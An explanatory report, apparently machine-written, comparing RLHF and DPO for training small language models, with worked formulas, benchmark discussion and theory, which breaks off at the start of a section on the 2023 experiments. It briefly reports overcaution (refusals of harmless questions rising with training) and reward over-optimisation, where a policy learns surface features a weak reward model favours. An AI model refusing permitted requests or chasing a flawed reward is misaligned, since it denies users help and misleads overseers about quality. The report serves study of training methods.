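# RLHF and DPO in small language models: effects on safety and factual accuracy

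## Background: how preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can write fluently and follow instructions, to change which answers it tends to give. For example, a clinic might have an assistant model small enough to fit on one graphics card and want it to tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests. The clinic could collect comparisons between answers and train the model on them with either method. Researchers disagree about which method is better, and about whether the choice matters much compared with the quality of the comparisons.

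### What counts as a small model

The size of a language model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no agreed cutoff for a small model. Shirali, Ooi and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing*, found published upper bounds of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, along with definitions based only on whether the model runs fast enough on a consumer device. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models inside a phone app, sets the limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a typical range of 1 to 12 billion but includes some models of about 20 billion. In this report, "small" means up to about 14 billion parameters. This limit is generous because some of the most careful comparisons of RLHF with DPO used 13-billion-parameter models, which a stricter limit would exclude.

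A model of this size runs easily on a single GPU, although training it takes much more memory. Each parameter takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 gigabytes and a 14-billion-parameter model about 28. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, even models with 26 and 31 billion parameters fit on one 80-gigabyte H100, a data-centre GPU.

People choose small models mainly for cost and control. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, says a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to serve as one with 70 to 175 billion. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that 3-billion-parameter models took about 45 milliseconds to extract a relation from a text on one RTX 4090, a gaming card, and that a 360-million-parameter model took about 120 milliseconds without a graphics card.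 Running a model locally also keeps the user's text away from outside companies, although the same paper warns that logs, unprotected disks and telemetry can still leak it. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes JAMN Bot, a policy assistant for university students built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and points out that a local model is a fixed file whose behaviour the institution can check. This matters for safety because a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model after it has been checked.

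However, small models are weaker and also fail in ways of their own. *Less Is More* gives the example of output in a valid data format with the wrong values in it. A training method that works on a large model also may not work on a small one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to GPT-3 at three sizes to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models. On a standard test of truthfulness, the trained models generally beat plain GPT-3, but the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than plain GPT-3 of the same size. Those models are now old, but this result is a good reason to want evidence from small models themselves.

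### From imitation to preferences

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Training the policy shifts probability from some answers to others.

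The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token in them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. SFT scores each token separately, but truth and safety depend on the whole answer. A model that would reproduce a hundred-token example perfectly except for the dose of a drug is penalised on only one or two tokens. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) says that SFT can teach factual reliability and safety if the examples contain enough of them, but does not optimise for them directly.

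Preference training uses comparisons between whole answers, which are often easier to get than expert demonstrations. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so any method that learns from such pairs has to treat preferences as probabilistic.

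The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a reward r, a single number for its quality, and sets

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins 88% of the time. These win rates depend only on the difference, so adding ten to every answer's reward doesn't change them. In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model learns the rewards from the pairs.

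The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all labellers' preferences fit on one scale. A gap of 0.4 between two answers on that scale corresponds to a 60% win rate. That could mean that every labeller picks the confident answer six times in ten, or that 60% of labellers always pick it and the rest never do. The model gives the same gap in both cases. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) notes that conventional DPO inherits this assumption and so tends to favour the majority's preferences. Who the majority were, and whether they liked hedged answers, matters a lot for an assistant that should sometimes admit ignorance.

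### The goal that both methods share

Training the policy only to maximise reward can fail because the rewards are estimates from a limited set of comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO, that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and that unchecked optimisation can also collapse the policy onto a few high-scoring answers. In bad cases, the policy starts producing gibberish that scores well.

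So both methods keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training (normally the SFT model), and charge the policy for moving away from it. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

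This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put both terms under one average. The goal then becomes β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first part, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. In words, the best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

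Suppose, for example, that someone asks a model whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and that the model has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (correct) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| "I have no comment" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| "Yes" (false) | 0.2 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Setting β = 1 multiplies the three reference probabilities by e, 1 and 1/e, giving 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.733, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the multipliers, which reduces the false answer's probability to nearly zero. The optimum still leaves that answer some probability because of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At β = 1, a policy that always answered "No" would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The unchanged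 model scores 0.30, and the optimal policy in the table scores 0.55.

The formula also matters for a small model's accuracy, because it means that preference training reweights answers the reference model can already give. If the model lacks a fact, the correct answer starts with a tiny probability and needs a large boost to become likely. Suppose a correct answer has probability 0.001 and a falsehood has 0.999. At β = 1, making them equally likely requires a reward gap of 6.9, which under Bradley–Terry means that labellers prefer the correct answer 999 times in 1,000. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.69 is enough, which means that labellers prefer it two times in three. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) used this lower value for DPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. But a low β also carries risks, because it lets the model move further from the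 reference model. When the same researchers trained with RLHF, they kept the KL divergence below 6 because refusals of harmless questions rose steeply above that.

Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF approximates π* with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), while DPO rearranges the formula so that Z(x) cancels and trains on the preference pairs alone. Under ideal conditions, the two methods would reach the same policy. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that in practice they can converge to very different policies, depending on which answers the preference data contain.

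Either method can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. A typical weight matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and trains only their 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as in the original. The inner dimension, 16 here, is called the rank. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that fine-tuning a small model takes a few hours on a graphics card, with or without LoRA or similar methods. LoRA also helps with controlled comparisons. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares six training objectives, including SFT and DPO, on identical data with identical adapters. LoRA is still in use. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes a strong coding model that consists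 of a rank-32 adapter for a 27-billion-parameter base.

### Measuring truthfulness

"Accurate" can mean that a model has broad knowledge or that it does not say false things, and different tests measure each. The usual knowledge test is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The usual truthfulness test is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions in 38 categories, written so that people with a common misconception would get them wrong. They include the coughing question and one about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, to which GPT-3 answered that this could lead to arthritis.

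TruthfulQA and MMLU scores can move independently. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to a 13-billion-parameter model with each of 14 preference datasets. With the best dataset, TruthfulQA rose from 56.6 to 69.3, while MMLU went from 55.4 to 55.3. No dataset changed MMLU by as much as one point. Consistent with the arithmetic above, the training changed which answers the model gave but added almost nothing to what it knew.

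TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore grade informativeness separately. Their best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human. They also found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of the popular errors in their training text. That finding is dated, and current models come close to the human baseline on the test's newer two-option version.

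TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form, because free-text answers need a grader. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to prepared true and false answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The test's creators responded with a two-option version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They found that models scored similarly on both versions and concluded that earlier results were probably valid.

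The answers in the new version also contain clues to which one is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features, such as its length, its hedging and its number of negative words. A basic classifier given only these features, again without the question, identified the true answer 68.9% of the time. Most of the signal came from negation, as might be expected when the questions are about myths and the right reply is often "no, it doesn't". The researchers have released a 476-question subset with most of this signal removed.

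The leak is a particular problem for studies of preference training because models learn style as well as substance from preference pairs. A model that has only learned to hedge and contradict could gain points on TruthfulQA without becoming more reliable about drug doses. A rise of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of greater accuracy unless another measure also improves.

One such measure is the hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain false or unsupported statements. The rate means little without the definition and any threshold used to calculate it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers counted only information absent from a text supplied with the question, and found a rate of 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Janiak and colleagues used a classifier that scores each summary between 0 and 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as factual. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 could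 only have reduced the number of summaries counted as factual, or left it unchanged.

### Measuring safety

The basic safety measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The rate depends heavily on which requests are tested. Before any preference training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in the Janiak study answered 17% of the harmful prompts in one test set, 58% in another and 91% in a third. The model is old, from 2023, and its SFT data contained no dedicated safety examples, but the spread is a reason not to compare rates from papers that used different prompts.

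A model that refuses everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, so a safety result is hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses or hedges on harmless requests. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a study of how to select safety data, measures over-refusal with the 250 safe prompts in a test called XSTest. Many of these prompts merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. The study counts a partial refusal as half a refusal. It also runs MMLU to check that the safer model has not lost general knowledge.

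### Language models as judges

With thousands of answers to assess, researchers usually use another language model, called an LLM judge, to check whether each one is false, harmful or evasive. Lin and colleagues used an early judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained on human verdicts, which predicted with 90–96% accuracy whether people would call an answer true. Most judges now work from written instructions. The Janiak study used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to compare each answer with a reference answer on several criteria and mark it better, worse or equal.

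LLM judges are known to be biased towards whichever answer comes first, or towards text that resembles their own. Janiak and colleagues tried to limit the first bias by counting ties as successes, and the second by picking a judge much larger than the models being tested. They also had experts grade 1,920 answers by the same criteria, and the judge agreed with them 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on whether a refusal came with useful alternatives. Most studies check their judges less thoroughly. The results suggest that LLM judges are good at spotting a refusal but less good at assessing subtler qualities. However, the Llama model used as the judge had also drafted the reference answers for two of the three safety test sets. People corrected the drafts, but the judge was still comparing other models' answers with something close to its own.

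A verdict of "better" also doesn't show in what way the answer was better. The same paper suggests that win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style and length rather than accuracy. On factual questions, a judge can only catch errors that it can recognise from its own knowledge or from a source it is given, and no choice of prompt removes this limit.

### Where people disagree

People training a model on one graphics card get three kinds of advice. Supporters of RLHF argue that it can correct the particular model's mistakes, because the model generates new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Supporters of DPO argue that it pursues the same goal with a simple classification loss on existing preference pairs, and so gets similar results with a simpler setup and less that can go wrong. Others recommend focusing on the data, arguing that changing the preference pairs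 affects truthfulness and safety more than changing the algorithm does.

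## The case for RLHF

People who recommend RLHF admit that it requires more components than DPO, but they think a separate reward model is worth the extra work. In the 2026 version of their survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal still call RLHF the dominant approach to alignment.

### The training loop

RLHF starts from the SFT model and a set of preference pairs. The developer copies the model and replaces its last layer, which outputs a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number. This copy becomes the reward model. Its loss on each pair is

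−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which is the Bradley–Terry model turned into a training signal. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer ahead by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it puts it behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly.

Training the policy is a cycle. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, write the reward for each token as

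score − β · log(π(token)/π_ref(token)),

where the score usually arrives only at the last token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07.

One score for a whole answer doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to predict from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is how much better things turned out than the value model predicted. Suppose that, for the question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the value model predicts 0.4 from the question alone and 0.9 once the answer has begun with "No". Ignoring the KL penalty, "No" has an estimated advantage of 0.5. If the finished answer then scores 1, the program could instead compare that score with the original prediction, which gives 0.6. The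 0.5 estimate is less noisy but includes any error in the value model's second prediction. Many implementations blend the two using generalised advantage estimation.

The update then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Generating answers is slow, so it is tempting to reuse each batch for several updates, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often changed the policy far too much. Their solution was to clip the incentive. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

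min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the advantage, ε is typically 0.2, and "clip" moves any ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearest end.

Suppose "No" had probability 0.30 when the policy generated it, and its advantage is 0.5. At first ρ is 1 and the objective is 0.50. Raising the probability to 0.36 makes ρ 1.2 and the objective 0.60. At 0.39, ρ is 1.3, but the clipped product stays at 0.60, and so does the minimum. Above 0.36, this token therefore contributes no gradient until the next batch. Taking the minimum matters when the probability falls even though the advantage is positive. If updates to other tokens lower the probability of "No" to 0.21, ρ is 0.7. The clipped product would be flat at 0.40, but the unclipped one is 0.35, so the minimum still has a gradient that raises the probability.

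Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without the limit, the average was −0.39. Those policies were tiny networks, but language models are trained with the same formula. RLHF normally uses both clipping and a KL penalty because clipping limits each step away from the policy that generated the current batch, while the penalty limits the total distance from the reference model.

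### What GRPO removes

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only score comes at the end of the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, removes the value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO keeps the clipping and the KL penalty, but moves the penalty from the reward into the loss.

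Every token in an answer gets the same advantage in this basic version. If the best of the four answers contains a wrong dose, the wrong dose also gets an advantage of 1.41, and only comparisons across many answers can single it out. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about quality from that prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more answers per prompt than PPO. Shao and colleagues used 64 when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, now old, on mathematics. The training raised its score on a test of school word problems from 82.9% to 88.2%. GRPO has since spread well beyond mathematics. DeepSeek also used it to match human preferences, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

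### Correcting the mistakes the model really makes

Standard DPO uses preference pairs collected before training. If another model wrote the answers, the pairs may miss mistakes that the model being trained makes, and correct others that it never makes. Suppose a clinic's model tends to quote adult doses for children, and none of the clinic's pairs shows this. DPO then has no direct signal about the habit. RLHF scores answers that the model writes during training, and these will eventually include an adult dose for a child. If the reward model has learned to recognise unsafe doses, it gives that answer a low score, and the next update makes such answers rarer.

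RLHF can also learn from prompts that have no labelled answers. The clinic might have 3,000 labelled pairs and 50,000 past questions from patients. DPO can train only on the 3,000 pairs, whereas RLHF can train a reward model on them and then use it to score the policy's answers to all 50,000 questions. *GIFT* (2025), which proposes a hybrid of GRPO and DPO, notes that a reward model gives a graded score for any prompt, while a preference pair shows only which of two answers was preferred.

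DPO can also train on fresh answers, as PPO and GRPO do. In online or iterative DPO, a developer samples new answers during training, has a person or a reward model label them, and continues training on the new pairs. This recovers much of the benefit, but it requires the sampling, and often the reward model, that DPO was supposed to avoid.

The reward model also stays useful for only a limited time. Its training pairs came from earlier models, so it has to extrapolate further as the policy changes. Shao and colleagues retrained the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of the older data. A clinic doing this with human labels would have to keep paying for labels during training.

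### What the pairs leave open

A more theoretical argument concerns answers that appear in none of the preference pairs. When Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) wrote *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, the best-known chatbots used PPO, but DPO often had the best scores on academic benchmarks. They suspected that DPO had a weakness that didn't show up in the benchmarks. They proved that the policies that minimise the DPO loss include every policy PPO can ideally reach, as well as some it cannot.

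The first half of the proof starts with DPO's implicit reward, β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which DPO puts into the same loss that trains a reward model. If a policy is optimal for a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible, then by the formula for π*, the policy's implicit reward equals the reward model's score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's reward from another's, so the policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss.

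Xu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that the reverse is false. One prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains a single pair, in which A is preferred to B.

| Answer | Reference model | One policy that minimises the DPO loss | PPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B (rejected) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C (not in the data) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

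If the policy gives the preferred answer A probability a and the rejected answer B probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). For any positive a, the loss is lowest when b is zero. It contains no term for a third answer, C, so DPO may move 90% of the probability to C even if nobody has assessed it. PPO can't do this if the reference model gives C zero probability, because PPO's optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor.

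Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, which weakens the theorem more than supporters of RLHF tend to admit. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495 for A and B and 0.01 for C. If the reward model mistakenly scores C 0.61 higher than A, then at β = 0.1 PPO's optimum makes C nine times as likely as A. The data can't rule out that mistake because no pair includes C. More generally, suppose the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability and the policy is flexible enough. Then, except in limiting cases where a probability reaches zero, any DPO solution is also PPO's optimum for some reward model that fits the pairs equally well, so the two methods have the same set of solutions.

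The remaining argument for RLHF is about training. If C starts to become more likely under PPO, the policy will generate it, and both its score and its KL penalty will enter the next update. At β = 0.1, an answer whose probability has grown from 0.01 to 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.45 each time the policy generates it. The reward model may still overrate C, but the reward has to be high enough to offset that penalty. DPO has no such check, so C's probability depends on the side effects of changing the probabilities of A and B.

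Xu and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, training small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. The preference pairs covered only some of the answers, and the reference probabilities of the unseen answers were well above zero. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low and found the best policy. This one toy problem shows only that DPO can raise the probability of unseen answers even when their reference probabilities are not zero. The same researchers report that PPO generally beat DPO on real language models, though PPO needed large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model to do well.

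*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a better reply to the objection. In its example, the problem is that the policy has too few parameters. Missing probability and missing labels cannot be the cause, because the reference model is uniform and there is unlimited clean data. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy's single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of A therefore always lowers the probability of B, the best answer.

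Suppose nearly all the pairs compare A with C. A wins 73% of these comparisons, and at β = 2, DPO matches that rate by setting θ to 0.5. This cuts B's probability from 0.33 to 0.19 and lowers the average reward from 1 before training to 0.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.33, raising B's probability to 0.45 and the average reward to 1.13. DPO would also have moved θ in the right direction if most pairs had compared A with B instead. DPO's result therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. RLHF avoids this dependence only if its reward model has learned all three rewards correctly.

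Gopalan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that real models, which have billions of parameters, run into the same problem. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on general preference data, using both ordinary DPO and a corrected version with extra variables to absorb the mismatch. On unfamiliar pairs from a separate benchmark, ordinary DPO reduced the model's accuracy at telling better answers from worse by 8%, while the corrected version increased it by 18%. The experiments did not include RLHF, so they are better evidence that DPO has this problem than that RLHF fixes it.

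### When the policy or the reward model falls short

These examples favour RLHF partly because they assume a good reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) drops that assumption and works out which method performs better when the reward model or the policy is too limited. It calls a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the right result, which is the true reward for a reward model and the optimal policy π* for a policy. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, there are four cases.

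| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Tie | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| Policy cannot | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

One example explains both the case where only the policy is limited and the case where only the reward model is. Two answers are equally good and a third is bad, but a limited model has to score the bad answer halfway between the two good ones. If the policy is limited, DPO leaves all three answers equally likely, because raising one good answer above the bad one pushes the other good answer below it, and the two effects cancel. RLHF with an accurate reward model can give up one good answer and put most of the probability on the other. If the reward model is limited instead, it learns to score all three answers the same, so RLHF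 learns nothing, while a flexible policy trained with DPO finds the optimum.

When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can represent exactly the same rewards, RLHF and standard DPO perform equally well, and online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can beat them both. But if only the policy is limited, online DPO can do worse than RLHF.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy has to assign a probability to each token before the rest of the answer exists. The ideal probability depends on the rewards of every continuation the reference model might produce. The policy's target is therefore more complicated than the reward model's, even if the two networks are the same size. If they are right, this matters a lot for small models, which have less spare capacity. LoRA restricts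 the policy further, although the researchers did not test it.

A simpler target should also take fewer comparisons to learn. Shi and colleagues study a simplified task with two-token answers, in which only k of an answer's d measurable features affect its reward. They prove that a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. They cite earlier work in which 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features were enough. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's for the same number of comparisons, ignoring constants.

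The proof is less useful in practice than this suggests. The fast rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is too slow for large problems. A practical version guarantees only a rate of √(k·log(d)/n). The limit on DPO applies only when n is at least around d², or a million pairs in this example. With that many pairs, the guaranteed error is about 0.02 for the practical version and about 0.001 for DPO. The theorem shows an advantage for an idealised reward model, but experiments are needed to test whether ordinary reward models share it.

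Shi and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, with prompts and preference pairs from a safety dataset. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as a stand-in for the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat DPO when only the policy was weak. DPO won when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were. The researchers attributed this last result to their reward model being more limited than the policy. They also compared a reward model with DPO's implicit reward using between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, and found that the reward model did better when pairs were scarce.

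The results match the theory, but the RLHF in these experiments did not use PPO. The researchers replaced it with a regression loss on pairs of fresh answers because that was more stable. They therefore avoided one of the main difficulties of running PPO on a small model.

### How good the reward model has to be

All of these arguments depend on the reward model. Gopalan and colleagues show that RLHF never lowers the average reward, but only if the reward model has learned the true reward accurately. Xu and colleagues did not study how to train a robust reward model, and in their programming experiments they used test cases to supply the true reward. A clinic has no equivalent of these test cases for most of its patients' questions.

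Labelling errors make the size of the reward model more important. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses the case where a share γ of the labels are effectively coin flips. DPO's shortfall is then at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ². At γ = 0.08, these terms are 0.08 and about 0.006, before constants. But the RLHF result requires a reward model whose width grows with the number of comparisons, and a small reward model may not meet that requirement.

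Supporters of RLHF sometimes point out that reward models can be much smaller than policies. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, but even that reward model is several times larger than many of the models in this report. A 1-billion-parameter reward model that hasn't learned the correct dose of a drug can't reliably reward answers that give it. At best it can learn features that correct answers tend to have, such as a confident tone or a recommendation to see a doctor, and the policy will then learn to produce those. The harder PPO optimises against such a reward model, the more its errors affect the policy, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

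However, the reward model can be larger than the policy, because only the policy has to run on the clinic's graphics card after training. The clinic could rent a larger machine to train a 1-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Shi and colleagues note that developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy. This may be a mistake for small models, because the researchers' theory favours RLHF most clearly when a good reward model trains a limited policy.

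## The case for DPO

Supporters of DPO start from the formula for π* that both methods share. The formula describes the best policy exactly, but RLHF needs a reward model, a constant supply of new answers and usually a value model to approach it. Rafailov and colleagues realised that the formula can also be solved for the reward, so a policy determines the reward for which it is best, apart from a constant for each prompt. Any language model, compared with its reference model, therefore already acts as a reward model, and a developer can fit it to the preference pairs without building a separate one.

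### From the shared goal to a loss

The derivation begins with the formula

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute because it depends only on the answer's probability under two models, but the second depends on Z(x), which nobody can compute.

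However, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Call the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r. Both respond to the same prompt, so both rewards include the same β · log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(β · log(π*(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π*(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))).

The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the policy π and adjust π until the labellers' actual choices are as probable as possible. For each pair, that means minimising

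−log σ(β · log(π(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)) − β · log(π(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x))).

DPO uses the same loss that trains the reward model in RLHF, but replaces the separate network's score with the implicit reward β · log(π/π_ref). It therefore fits the rewards and trains the policy in a single step. The loss has no explicit KL penalty, but β and the reference model still discourage the policy from moving far from the reference.

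Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Each reward function then matches exactly one policy, and the constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof assumes that the model can represent any policy, and Shi and colleagues argue for RLHF on the grounds that a small model often can't.

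### What one update does

Suppose a clinic is partway through training a model with β = 0.1. In one preference pair, the chosen answer gives the correct dose of a drug and the rejected answer gives a wrong one. The two answers have the following log-probabilities.

| Answer | Policy | Reference model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

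Compared with the reference model, the policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as likely and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The implicit rewards differ by 0.3, so the policy predicts that labellers will prefer the chosen answer 57% of the time. The loss is −log 0.57, or about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical.

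The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ factor is a weight equal to the probability that the policy still assigns to the wrong ranking. It is about 0.43 here. If the policy ranked the pair wrongly by 2, the weight would be 0.88, and if it ranked the pair correctly by 2, the weight would be 0.12. As in reward-model training, the pairs ranked wrongly have the most influence.

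The remaining factor, β, scales the update, but it also determines how far the policy has to move. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to be 20 wider than in the reference model, compared with 4 at β = 0.5. A higher β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as in RLHF.

A cruder method would drop the weight and raise the chosen answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's equally on every pair. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so this method keeps lowering the rejected answer's long after the policy has learned the preference. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on summarisation, the model's output degenerated, and one summary consisted almost entirely of the word "when". DPO's fading weight is meant to prevent this. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the answers, so the chosen answer can still become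 less likely if the rejected one's probability falls faster (likelihood displacement).

The published code for the DPO loss is about six lines long, and training doesn't require the model to generate text. The reference model doesn't have to stay in memory if all its log-probabilities are computed once, before the first update, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) did when training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with DPO.

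Rafailov and colleagues also offer a reason why PPO is harder to stabilise. The term β · log Z(x) does not affect which policy is best, but leaving it out of the reinforcement learning objective can make the updates very noisy. PPO can compensate with a value model, while DPO does not need to estimate the term because it cancels.

### The 2023 experiments

The original tests of DPO covered three tasks and used models of up to 6 billion parameters that are now obsolete.

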